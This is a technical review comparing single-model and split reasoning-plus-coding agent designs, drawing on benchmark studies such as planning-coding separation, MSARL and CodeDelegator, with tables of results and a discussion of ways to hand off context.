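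ToRL scores lower on AIME 2024 here than in its own paper because the score here is an average over 16 attempts. The new model beats ToRL by only a few points, and ToRL already used some of the same remedies, such as leaving out the interpreter's output. Combining code with reinforcement learning therefore seems to matter much more than the remedies. Code helped with algebra, number theory and combinatorics, but hardly at all with geometry, where the hard part is usually setting the problem up correctly.

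On the two AIME contests, 39.4% of the model's correct responses included at least one piece of code that didn't run, and the researchers think the error messages prompted it to revise its approach. This supports letting the reasoning model see the errors, since an error sometimes exposes a wrong assumption about the problem. A separate coding model might fix the code without reporting that assumption. Seeing the output doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though, since all the code ran in 36.0% of the wrong responses.

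The model's responses were also short, averaging about 1,700 tokens, including code, on the AIME contests and OlymMATH. Of these responses, 34.4% were correct. A model of the same size that reasoned at length in text got 44.7% right but used about 13,800 tokens. Crowded context is therefore a weak objection to the integrated design on mathematics problems like these. It is a stronger objection for software projects, where an agent may read dozens of files and run hundreds of commands.

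The training method SimpleTIR, described in *When to Trust Tools?* (2026), makes training more stable by discarding any attempt that includes a turn with neither code nor a final answer. Another method, THOR, rewards the model both for the final answer and for each piece of code that runs, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). By September 2025, the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) had called this kind of tool use "a baseline feature of advanced agentic models".

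However, all these experiments compare models that run code with models that don't, or with other models that do. They show that one model can learn both jobs, but not that it does them better than two separate models. Developers can also train models to split the work. ZenML describes how Cosine, which builds coding agents for companies, trained separate models to coordinate the work and to carry it out. Cognition regards poor communication between agents as mainly a training problem, and plans to train its future models to communicate better.

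### When the reasoning model is also a good programmer

The gap in programming skill that justified pairing DeepSeek-R1 with Claude Sonnet has narrowed. In the Latent Space interview, Murray dates the change to December 2025, when two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, could turn a good specification into a finished code change with very little help. Devin's share of the commits (saved code changes) in Cognition's own repositories rose from 16% in January 2026 to 80% in March. Cognition makes Devin and reported these figures itself, and better tools around the model may explain some of the rise.

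Better models can also make a division of labour unnecessary. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 came out in early 2025, Yan says, much of the work of updating Devin was removing parts it no longer needed. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change in research. Older systems passed each task through a fixed series of roles, each with its own handwritten prompt, and developers had to redesign the series for new kinds of task. Newer models choose the next action themselves.

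If the reasoning model programs as well as the coding model, a hand-off adds no skill. The best counterargument is that a model's skill depends on its context. Suppose a model writes correct code 95% of the time in a fresh context but only 85% of the time in a crowded one. Handing the job to a fresh instance of the same model then produces correct code more often, provided the hand-off itself succeeds more than about 89% of the time.

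Specialist models still exist. Cognition trained a small model called SWE-check to find bugs, and says it matches Claude Opus 4.6 on the company's internal tests while running about ten times faster. A narrow job that comes up thousands of times a day can justify its own model, even when a general model could do it equally well.

Cognition had less success when it let SWE-1.5, its own cheap, fast model, do the work and consult the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 on difficult points. SWE-1.5 often failed to recognise when it needed help or what to request. Its successor, SWE-1.6, is much better at programming and got better results, though still not as good as Cognition wanted. This is a problem for the specialisation argument, because a reasoning model that is weak at programming has the most to gain from a separate coding model but may also write the worst requests. Cognition got better results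 from pairing Claude and GPT models, both strong at programming. Some were better at debugging and others at writing tests, and sending each subtask to the more suitable model helped with difficult problems.

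## Does splitting the work give better answers?

When a split system beats a single model, as Cognition's pairs of Claude and GPT models did on difficult problems, there are three likely reasons. The coding model may be a better programmer. It may work from a cleaner context, or keep the reasoning model's context cleaner. Or the system may do more computation, because two models usually produce more text and make more attempts than one.

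People often confuse these causes, and only some of them are reasons to use a second model. If the second model is better at coding, a developer could use it as the main model. If a crowded context makes the main model's answers worse, the developer could clear or summarise the context. If the gain comes from extra computation, the developer could run the single model again.

### More computation

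A system of several agents makes several model calls per question, so comparing it with one pass by one model doesn't show whether a better result comes from the teamwork or the extra calls. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies of multi-agent systems and found 123 comparisons in which the agents beat a single pass. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared once the single model could also answer the question several times.

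One of the nine studies shows how this happens. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single run got 67.0% right, a debate among five agents got 71.5%, and a majority vote over the five agents' first answers, before any of them had read the others', got 74.7%. The debate's gain over a single run therefore came from having five answers, and the discussion itself reduced that gain.

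These agents debate rather than delegate, so the results don't apply directly to a coding model. But comparisons involving code can be unfair in the same way. If a coding model gets four attempts at a program, the single model also needs four for the comparison to be fair.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five multi-agent arrangements, giving each the same total number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. In the arrangement most like a chain of hand-offs, a planner breaks the question into steps, each worker gets an equal share of the tokens and passes its findings on, and a final call combines them. The questions required linking several facts, and no agent ran code. The single agent came first, or statistically tied for first, at every token limit except the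 smallest, 100 tokens, which is too few for any useful reasoning.

They also give a theoretical argument. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the whole context, and *M* a message that one agent writes from *C* and sends to another. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Anyone who has *C* could write *M* themselves and then do exactly what its recipient would have done. So the best possible use of *C* is at least as good as the best possible use of *M*.

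Real models don't use information perfectly, so splitting the work could give better answers for two reasons. A model may read a long context badly, in which case a short message could be more useful to it, as Tran and Kiela acknowledge. The recipient may also be more skilled than the sender, which the inequality doesn't account for because it compares ideal readers.

When accuracy is equal, higher token use is a reason not to split the work. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent choosing from a library of skills can come close to a multi-agent system's performance with far fewer tokens and less delay. The approach breaks down when the library has too many similar skills.

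### A better model for the part

*Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of pairing different models. For each programming problem, a planner writes a numbered plan in ordinary language, without code. A coder then writes the program from the problem and the plan. The researchers collected three plans per problem from each planner, gave the same plans to every coder, and averaged the scores.

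Only the benchmark runs the coder's code, and only to mark it, so the coder sees no error messages and gets no second attempt. The study therefore tests whether one model can plan for another, but leaves out the debugging that a separate coding model would normally take over.

The table shows the percentage of 175 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench that each coder solved. The number at the end of a Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

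| Coder | No plan | Its own plan | Plan from Qwen3.5-27B | Plan from GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.57 | 24.95 | 37.71 | 50.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.43 | 31.62 | 40.19 | 53.52 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.86 | 48.19 | 48.19 | 68.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.14 | 56.57 | not tested | 72.95 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.71 | 66.86 | not tested | 66.86 |

Splitting the work gave worse answers than having the planner write the code itself. The 27B model solved 46.86% of the problems when it wrote the code, but only 37.71% were solved when it wrote a plan and the 4B model did the coding. The split still beat a 32B model working without a plan, which solved 27.43%, but that model belongs to an older generation. Splitting the work may still be worthwhile if the small model is cheap enough.

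One pair did beat both of its members. With GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, planning and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash coding, the pair scored 72.95%, compared with 65.71% for GPT alone and 65.14% for DeepSeek alone. This is the study's best evidence for combining models, although the lead over GPT alone is only about 13 problems. The gain also didn't recur on Code2Bench, a set of 217 function-writing tasks, where GPT-5.6-Sol did best when it followed its own plans, scoring 41.17% against 40.25% for the same pair.

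Most of the improvement seems to come from the planner. With plans from GPT-5.6-Sol, the two 27B coders and the three largest ones all scored between 66% and 73% on LiveCodeBench. This weakens the case for a specialist coding model, because a mid-sized coder does about as well as a huge one once the plan is good. Dividing the job into two stages did little by itself. Of the 14 models that worked from their own plans on LiveCodeBench, 8 did worse than when they wrote the code without a plan.

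Wang, Sun and colleagues also report that in 27 of 44 mixed pairs, the coder did at least as well with the other model's plans as with its own. About half of the pairs should come out ahead even if mixing has no advantage, because if one of two models is the better planner, swapping plans helps the other model and hurts the better planner. So the result mainly shows that models can follow each other's plans.

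Sometimes one model is better at planning and another at coding. On one problem, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B each failed alone, and the only pairing that worked had Qwen planning and Ministral coding. Qwen found the right way to count the cases but couldn't turn its plan into a correct program. Ministral coded that plan correctly, but when it planned for itself, it picked a method that failed.

The researchers also trained three small coders on a million ordinary programming examples unrelated to plans. When a coder got better at working alone, it almost always got better at following plans too, whichever model had written them. Developers can therefore improve a coder without retraining the planner, which weakens the argument that only an integrated design can improve as a whole.

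Two features of the set-up favour the split. The coder always receives the full problem, so any requirement missing from a careless specification still reaches it. The researchers also switched off thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. This handicaps a model working alone, which would otherwise do much of its planning there. Qwen3.5-27B solved 46.86% of these problems with thinking off and no plan. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) reports 87% for the same model with thinking on, using a larger set of LiveCodeBench problems. The sets differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap that wide suggests that current models can do much of the planning themselves.

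*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite pattern in web research. In teams with one coordinator, strong subagents under a weak coordinator did better than weak subagents under a strong one, in all three model families tested. This is probably because the hard part of web research is finding things, which the subagents do, while the hard part of competitive programming is choosing an algorithm. A developer should probably give the stronger model the harder part of the work. Using a strong model for both jobs may be better still. In a separate trial, mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model.

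### A cleaner context

There is good evidence that unrelated material in the context makes models reason worse. Rodionov and colleagues gave five reasoning models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, first in isolation and then under three other conditions: after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, after the model had solved an unrelated problem in the same conversation, and alongside a second, independent problem in the same message. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

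| Model | Alone | After Shakespeare | After another problem | Two problems at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 67.0 | 62.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 71.0 | 52.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 69.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 82.5 | 67.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 65.0 |

The models nearly always reasoned less as well. The largest drop was on the GPQA Diamond science questions, where Gemini used 74% fewer reasoning tokens after an unrelated exchange. The models usually dismissed the Shakespeare as irrelevant in a sentence and weren't confused by it. They reached a first answer after nearly as much reasoning as they did without the unrelated text, but then did much less checking.

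The researchers showed this by cutting the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and letting Qwen3-32B write them again. The model stopped reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time with nothing else in the context, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in front.

In another experiment, they took reasoning that models had produced after the Shakespeare, added "Wait, let's check everything again", and let the models continue. Half the runs kept the Shakespeare and half removed it. Removing it raised Gemma's accuracy from 68.3% to 71.8%, close to its score on the problems alone. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%, well short of its original 74.5%. At least for Qwen, removing the extra text later doesn't seem to work as well as leaving it out from the start.

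This supports giving the coding a fresh context, but the effect on code was mostly smaller. On LiveCodeBench, a long irrelevant text lowered accuracy from 87% to 85% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 89% to 88% for gpt-oss-120b. An unrelated earlier exchange lowered each model's accuracy by six points. When gpt-oss-120b had to write two programs in one response, it solved only 51% of the problems that came first.

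The extra text in these experiments was useless by design. Replacing the Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and proofs did about the same harm, but those weren't chosen to help with the problems either. The context of an integrated design also contains information the model needs, such as the user's remark about cancelled orders and the error message that exposes a wrong assumption. A fresh context removes the clutter but may remove this information too. The study didn't involve writing specifications or debugging programs, so it doesn't show whether removing the clutter helps more than losing the information hurts.

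Reasoning can also use up the output tokens a model needs for its code. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, gave seven open models (7 to 32 billion parameters) a limit of 32,000 output tokens for reasoning and code combined. A model overflows when it uses all of these tokens on reasoning and never begins its answer. Most models rarely overflowed on simple functions, but some did in more than half of their attempts on harder benchmarks.

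At first this looks like a reason to give the code its own model and its own budget. The details suggest otherwise:

- In 94% of the overflows, the model had got stuck in a loop, repeating the same passage over and over.
- Several models often overflowed on a test where the answer was only a short value, so the length of the code can't be the whole explanation.
- Overflow fell sharply with size across three models of the same family, and the 32B model almost never overflowed on the easier tests.

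A reasoning model stuck in a loop wouldn't get as far as calling a coding model either. Twist and colleagues tested a simpler remedy that needs only one model. They stopped the reasoning after a set number of tokens and made the model answer. With a suitable limit, a 7B model trained for code gained almost 20 percentage points on average. Turning reasoning off was a worse general solution, because it lowered the 32B model's score by 25 points on LiveCodeBench and 30 on another set of contest problems. These were single attempts without tools, so a model that runs code as it goes may behave differently.

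### MSARL

MSARL is a two-agent system for mathematics, built on the idea that using tools interferes with reasoning. Wang, Liu and colleagues began *Reducing Cognitive Overhead in Tool Use via Multi-Small-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with a pilot experiment on MATH-500. They prompted three small models, of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, to solve the problems either in text alone or in text mixed with Python that the system would run. Each model made five attempts at every problem under each prompt. DeepSeek-R1 then judged what share of the attempts took a sound approach.

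Adding code generally lowered this share, by between 0.02 and 0.18 depending on the difficulty of the problems. The drop was largest on fairly easy problems and smaller on the hardest ones. Qwen3-4B was the exception. The researchers conclude that a single model struggles to reason and handle code at the same time.

The scoring makes that conclusion shaky. The judge had to overlook minor arithmetic slips, which are the mistakes that running code prevents. The paper's main results instead count correct final answers, and by that measure one of the pilot's models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, solves 66.0% of MATH-500 in text and 75.6% with code. So code may have improved its answers while making its reasoning look worse. A larger model in the same results fell from 74.8% to 70.4% with code, so the evidence on interference is mixed. The pilot also doesn't test whether two models do better than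 one, because it only compares using code with not using it.

The full system does use two models, but it divides the work differently from Agentic Reasoning:

1. The reasoner works through the problem and writes any code itself.
2. The code runs in a sandbox.
3. A second model, the helper, reads the code and its output. It writes one sentence on what the code does and one on what the output means.
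4. The reasoner continues from the helper's explanation.

In MSARL, the reasoner still does all the programming, and the helper only interprets the results. MSARL also allows only one tool call per problem, so there is no repeated debugging to keep out of the reasoner's context. The main argument for a separate coding model is therefore left largely untested.

Wang, Liu and colleagues train the two models together. The helper writes three explanations of the same output and the reasoner finishes the problem from each one. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The score for explanation *j* is its advantage,

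*A<sub>j</sub>* = (*R<sub>j</sub>* − *μ*) / (*σ* + *η*),

where *R<sub>j</sub>* is its reward, *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the three rewards, and *η* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The helper learns to prefer explanations that score above the group's mean. For the reasoner, the paper uses the average of the three advantages. As printed, that average is always zero, because deviations from a mean cancel out, and the reasoner would learn nothing from it. The actual training code may do something different.

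The main results also have a problem. This table gives the percentage of problems solved in each of five sets, the average the paper reports, and the plain mean of the five columns. AMC 2023 is another American school contest, and OlympiadBench contains harder competition problems. Both single-model rows use Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the model MSARL's reasoner starts from.

| System | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 | Reported average | Plain mean |
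|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, text only | 10.0 | 10.0 | 66.0 | 31.0 | 62.5 | 35.9 | 35.9 |
| One model, running code | 23.3 | 20.0 | 75.6 | 48.5 | 62.5 | 50.0 | 46.0 |
| MSARL before training | 23.3 | 20.0 | 74.4 | 47.0 | 62.5 | 52.6 | 45.4 |
| MSARL after training | 16.7 | 16.7 | 77.6 | 49.0 | 57.5 | 55.9 | 43.5 |

In the reported averages, the trained MSARL is 5.9 points ahead of the single model that runs code, but in the plain means it is 2.5 points behind. The reported average equals the plain mean for the four systems in the paper that neither run code nor use two agents. Pooling all the problems would put MSARL slightly ahead, because it gained on the two largest sets, but pooling wouldn't reproduce the reported averages either.

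The differences are small. MSARL, which splits the work, solved ten more problems than the single model on MATH-500 and five fewer across the two AIME contests and AMC 2023. When each system answered eight times and took a majority vote, the simple average of the scores was 50.6 for MSARL and 49.2 for the single model.

The most useful comparison is between the single model and MSARL before training, because neither has had the extra training. The single model scores 46.0 and MSARL scores 45.4, so adding the helper made almost no difference. Even a clear lead for the trained version wouldn't show that the split caused it, since the single model didn't receive the same training.

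### Results by type of task

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements on six kinds of task, giving each the same tools, prompts and overall budget. The centralised arrangement, in which a coordinator hands out subtasks and checks the results, is the closest to a split design, although none of the teams paired a reasoning model with a dedicated coding model. The table shows changes from the single agent's score, averaged over eight or nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

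| Task | Single agent, % solved | Change with a coordinator | Change with the best multi-agent arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +80.8% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8 | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2 | −3.1% | −2.1% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4 | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8 | −50.3% | −39.1% |

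The financial questions divide naturally because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at how a merger would affect operations, without waiting for each other. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

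A calculation in the middle of a chain of reasoning is more like the Minecraft task, because the reasoning model has to wait for the result. Any benefit from the split would have to come from the coding model's skill or context.

On the two benchmarks closest to programming, adding a coordinator didn't help. The evidence of harm is weak, though, because each benchmark was tested on only 20 tasks. Each model's score in each arrangement is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, so a 3% relative drop on SWE-bench Verified could easily be due to chance.

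Kim and colleagues also suggest that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. This rule correctly predicted the outcome in 15 of 16 combinations of model and programming benchmark. If it holds generally, splitting the work will become less useful as models improve. But single agents scored almost the same on the financial and command-line tasks, and adding a coordinator greatly improved results on one and worsened them on the other. The threshold also depends on a statistical interaction that the researchers treat as only suggestive after allowing for the small number of benchmarks. Whether a task divides into independent parts seems to be the better guide to whether splitting it will help.

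### What would settle it

None of these experiments varies one cause at a time on tasks where a model writes code, runs it and fixes it. A better experiment would give every system the same problems and vary which model writes the code and how much of the conversation it sees.

| Who writes the code | Sees the whole conversation | Sees only a specification |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning model | Integrated design | A fresh instance of the same model |
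| A different coding model | The coding model receives everything | The coding model receives a short request |

Comparing the rows would show what a better coding model adds, and comparing the columns would show whether a short context helps more than the missing information hurts. It would also be worth testing a fork of the reasoning model that sees the whole conversation, writes the code and returns only the result. Comparing this with the integrated design would show how much it helps to keep the debugging out of the main context.

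Comparisons between a split system and a single model need to control for computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi sensibly proposes that researchers give the single model at least as much of every matched resource as the split system if they want to show that splitting helps, and no more than the split system if they want to show that it doesn't. The resources include thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent attempts and code runs. Matching only one of them can mislead, because two systems might use the same number of tokens while one makes five times as many attempts.

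The experiment would also need far more than 20 tasks. If two designs each solve about half the tasks, reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points takes roughly 1,600 tasks, or fewer if the analysis compares the designs task by task. The tasks should range from one-line calculations to programs that take several attempts, and the conversations before them should range from short to very long.

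The three possible causes would produce different results. If the gain comes from the coding model's skill, it should grow with the gap in programming ability between the two models and vanish when they are the same model. If it comes from a cleaner context, a fresh instance of the same model should be enough to produce it, and it should be largest in long conversations. If it comes from extra computation, it should disappear when both setups use the same amount. Researchers would have to test this on current models with thinking switched on, because the skill gap and the sensitivity to cluttered context vary greatly between models.

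## Ways of passing context to the coding model

A split design depends on what the reasoning model sends with the subtask. It can send a free-text request, a summary of its reasoning so far, the full reasoning trace, shared files, or a typed specification that refers to live data.

If a value is missing, the oxygen calculation can return a plausible but wrong number, and the reasoning model would get no warning. Without the carbon dioxide reading, the answer fell from 28.1% to 26.6%, which would produce an oxygen pressure in the air sacs of 130 mmHg instead of the target of 140. Without the air pressure, the answer stayed at 28.1% when the patient needed 34.3%, which would produce only about 104 mmHg.

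The reasoning model had the carbon dioxide reading, so a better hand-off could have passed it to the coding model. But the reasoning model may never have been given the air pressure, in which case no hand-off could have supplied it.

| Form | What the coding model sees | What it has to guess | Cost in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text request | Whatever the reasoning model wrote | Anything the request leaves out | The length of the request, usually short |
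| Summary | The request and a condensed version of the reasoning | Details missing from the summary | The length of the summary, plus the cost of writing it |
| Full trace | Everything in the reasoning model's context | Which parts matter and which are out of date | The whole context |
| Shared files | The files, and any explanation of them | What the files are for and what unlabelled data means | A few tokens per file path, plus whatever the model reads |
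| Typed specification with references | The goal, a description of each input, and the required outputs | Anything that has no field | A short description of each input, however large the input is |

The coding model rereads this material in every round, so pasting in data can use many tokens. A table with 847 rows and 12 columns takes about 30,000 tokens at three tokens per cell, or 150,000 over five rounds. A variable name and a short description of the same table might take 50 tokens per round.

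### Free-text requests

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a typical free-text hand-off. The main model fills in two fields, "task" and "context", and the coding subagent can access only those fields and the files in the workspace. Every call starts a new conversation. The main model's instructions contain the phrase "Include relevant context" but don't specify what counts as relevant.

Agentic Reasoning's template is safer in one respect, because it always includes the user's original question. In the oxygen case, this would give the coding model the carbon dioxide reading if the user had put it in the question, but not if the reasoning model had found it later in a file.

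A capable coding model can't make up for a missing fact. In an experiment from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), agents had to share facts in at most 64 tokens. Two Qwen models made a total of 17 errors on one type of question. Each time, the discussion lacked a fact the model needed, and the same model answered correctly when it was given all the facts. The first speaker had enough tokens to send all three of its relevant facts, but its instructions suggested sending at most two. Limiting the length of a request can therefore do harm even when it saves few tokens.

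### Summaries and full traces

A summary can supply facts that the reasoning model left out of its request, which is the purpose of the Mind Map in Agentic Reasoning. However, short summaries tend to keep facts and lose the restrictions on how to use them, as *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found with private information. For example, a summary might keep the time of an appointment but drop the instruction not to mention it in a report. The rule that cancelled orders don't count is a similar restriction, so a summary of that conversation could plausibly keep the file name and the month but lose the rule.

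Passing the full trace avoids this loss, but the coding model then has to find the relevant parts. If the conversation contains an early carbon dioxide reading of 40 and a later correction to 48, it has to use the corrected value.

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, compared three ways of giving context to subagents on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks such as searching the web and working with files. They changed only the context each subagent received. They report average scores of 86% with an instruction alone, 84% with the main model's full context, and 96% when the main model selected the relevant parts.

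Their scores by difficulty level don't match those averages and instead correspond to 42, 42 and 46 correct answers, or 84%, 84% and 92%. Selecting the context still came first, but by four questions, which is weak evidence. The result also depends on how well the main model chooses what to send.

### Shared files

Files let agents exchange exact values and large datasets without copying them into a message. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes a system for long computer simulations. Its agents communicate only through folders with a fixed layout. One agent writes a specification of the problem, another turns it into a plan, and a third carries out the plan. The third never sees the specification, so every step of the plan has to be self-contained. An engineer approves both the specification and the plan, and so has two chances to notice a missing value.

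*MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a system for mathematical research in which the coordinating agent passes files from one subagent to the next without reading them. This keeps the coordinator's context small and the files unaltered, but the coordinator can't notice when something is missing from a file.

Files can also pass on lessons from earlier failures. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), where agents write mathematics in a form that a computer can check, the coordinator can give a subagent a list of statements already known to be false, with counterexamples. The subagent avoids repeating those mistakes without reading the other agents' failed attempts.

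A coding model can filter a file with a program instead of reading all of it, so even a very large file may use few tokens. The model still has to know what the data means. For example, if an order file has a status column with codes from 1 to 4, the model needs another source to find out which code means "cancelled".

### Typed specifications and live data

A typed specification has fixed fields, each with a declared kind of value. A specification for the oxygen calculation could require a number for carbon dioxide pressure, and the harness could block the request while that field is blank. It would catch a missing air pressure only if the designer had included a field for it, and even then a default value of 760 mmHg would hide the problem again.

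Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, compared free text with a structured JSON list of requirements. A small model, Qwen3-8B, had to choose settings that met a user's requirements in 48 invented business tasks, and the requirements passed through several agents. These are the numbers of correct results when nobody was attacking the system:

| Hand-off | Sent directly | After another model shortened the message |
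|---|---|---|
| Free text | 18 of 48 | 12 of 48 |
| Structured JSON | 21 of 48 | 21 of 48 |

The difference in direct messages is too small to mean much. Structure seems to help more when another model condenses the message on the way. Structure increased token use by only about 5% on average across all the study's conditions, including those with attacks.

Giving the coding model correct entries matters more than giving it structured ones. In one test in *Facts Without Rules*, a typed list of who could see each piece of information prevented leaks in all 48 cases. With the wrong entries in the list, 44 of the 48 cases leaked, as many as with no restriction at all.

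Some systems let the model work on live data by *reference*, using a name that points to an object in a running program. Cheng, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs*, tested this on a network of 25 academic papers and the citations between them. In the conventional version, the model received the network as text and had to rewrite all of it to make a change. With references, it could change a single entry. The model passed 83% of the tests with references and 33% without, but took 77 seconds on average instead of 31. The experiment used only six requests.

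*CaveAgent* (Ran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives a model access to Python objects by variable name and reports 28.4% fewer tokens overall, and up to 51% fewer on tasks with a lot of data. The paper covers object sharing between agents only in case studies, so these figures don't show how many tokens a hand-off between models would save. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a model works directly on objects in a running Python program.

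Passing context by reference requires a data store that the harness can make available to both models. If the coding model can change the shared objects, a mistake in its code can corrupt data that the reasoning model relies on later.

### CodeDelegator

*CodeDelegator* (Fei, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) combines a typed specification with references to live data. A reasoning model called the Delegator plans the work but never writes or runs code. It gives each subtask to a new coding model, called a Coder, which starts with an empty context and its own Python session.

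In the example, the user wants a market report on competitors' prices for the iPhone 15. The Delegator divides the work into collecting the data, cleaning it, and analysing it for the report. The table shows the hand-off for the cleaning step. The first three rows are the specification the Coder receives, and the other four are the result it returns.

| Part | Purpose | In the example |
|---|---|---|
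| Directive | Describes the goal and any constraints in ordinary language | Remove rows that repeat a product ID, fill each missing price with the previous one, drop rows with no product ID, and convert prices to US dollars |
| Input bindings | Refer to the data, with its type, shape and sample values | A raw table of 847 rows and 12 columns, and a set of exchange rates |
| Return schema | Sets the names, types and conditions of the outputs | A clean table in US dollars with no missing prices or product IDs |
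| Status | Reports success or failure | Success |
| Artifacts | Refer to the finished outputs | The clean table, with 821 rows and 12 columns |
| Summary | Describes the outcome briefly | Removed duplicates, filled in missing prices and converted the currency |
| Diagnostics | Explain the cause of any failure | None |

The next Coder receives the clean table as a Python object, so no model has to copy out 821 rows. Coders can read their input objects but not change them, which protects the shared data from their mistakes.

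When a Coder finishes, the system discards its code, error messages, failed attempts and local variables. The Delegator keeps only the short result, so its context grows with the number of subtasks rather than with the amount of debugging. It then chooses one of three actions:

- **Proceed:** save the outputs and start the next subtask.
- **Retry:** send a clearer specification to a new Coder, if the first one failed because something was ambiguous or missing.
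- **Replan:** change how the work is divided, if the subtask itself was badly chosen or the retries have run out.

The pricing example also shows what a return schema can miss. Once the Coder has removed repeated product IDs, each product has only one row, so filling a missing price with the previous row's price copies the price of a different product. The finished table has no missing prices, so it satisfies the schema, but some of the prices may be wrong. A careful Delegator might question the filled-in prices mentioned in the summary, but it has no record of how many the Coder filled or which ones.

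### How well CodeDelegator works

Fei and colleagues compared CodeDelegator with two single-agent designs, ReAct and CodeAct, on MCPMark, a set of 127 tasks that involve reading and changing data in five kinds of software. All three used the model DeepSeek-V3.2. The table shows the percentage of tasks each completed.

| Software | CodeDelegator | CodeAct | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | 49.2 | 39.0 | 35.0 |
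| GitHub | 38.0 | 27.9 | 18.5 |
| Notion | 34.8 | 19.4 | 13.4 |
| Playwright (web browsing) | 27.0 | 9.7 | 13.0 |
| PostgreSQL (databases) | 41.7 | 36.2 | 52.4 |
| All tasks | 38.4 | 26.4 | 25.8 |

The Delegator and the Coders use the same model, so specialisation can't explain the gain of 12 percentage points over CodeAct. That gain is some of the best evidence that a clean context helps with programming.

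But extra computation could account for part of the gain. The single agents had to stop after 200 steps or 10 errors. The Delegator could start up to 100 rounds of work, and each Coder could take 20 steps, which allows up to 2,000 coding steps. Most tasks probably needed far fewer, but CodeDelegator had more room to recover from mistakes.

In one ablation on the same tasks, replacing the typed hand-offs and separate workspaces with ordinary-language messages lowered the score by 4.7 points, to 33.7%. In a second, a single agent that still kept track of subtasks and variables scored 27.9%, 10.5 points below the full system. So about half of the gain over a single agent remained when the two roles communicated in ordinary language. The first ablation changed the messages and the workspaces together, so the typed format may account for only part of the 4.7-point drop.

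PostgreSQL is the exception, with ReAct ahead by more than 10 points. Fei and colleagues suggest that a program that makes several database changes in a loop can fail halfway and leave the database inconsistent, whereas ReAct makes one change at a time and sees the result before making the next. Discarding the trace could also make recovery harder, because closing a Coder's Python session doesn't undo its database changes, and the next Coder depends on a brief diagnosis to learn what they were.

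The gains were smaller on τ²-bench, where an agent has to talk to a simulated customer and update the company's records. The first figure in each cell is the average success rate for one run, and the second is the rate of success in all four runs.

| Model and setting | ReAct | CodeAct | CodeDelegator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, retail | 79.6 / 58.8 | 70.2 / 47.0 | 82.0 / 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, airline | 58.5 / 36.0 | 59.0 / 32.0 | 63.5 / 46.0 |
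| GPT-5, retail | 78.7 / 58.8 | 75.0 / 57.1 | 80.9 / 60.5 |
| GPT-5, airline | 57.0 / 42.0 | 56.5 / 40.0 | 62.0 / 42.0 |

CodeDelegator always did best on a single run, but it beat ReAct by only 2 to 5 points. It was much more consistent than ReAct in only one of the four settings. CodeAct usually did worse than ReAct here, so comparing CodeDelegator only with CodeAct would make the split look more useful than it is.

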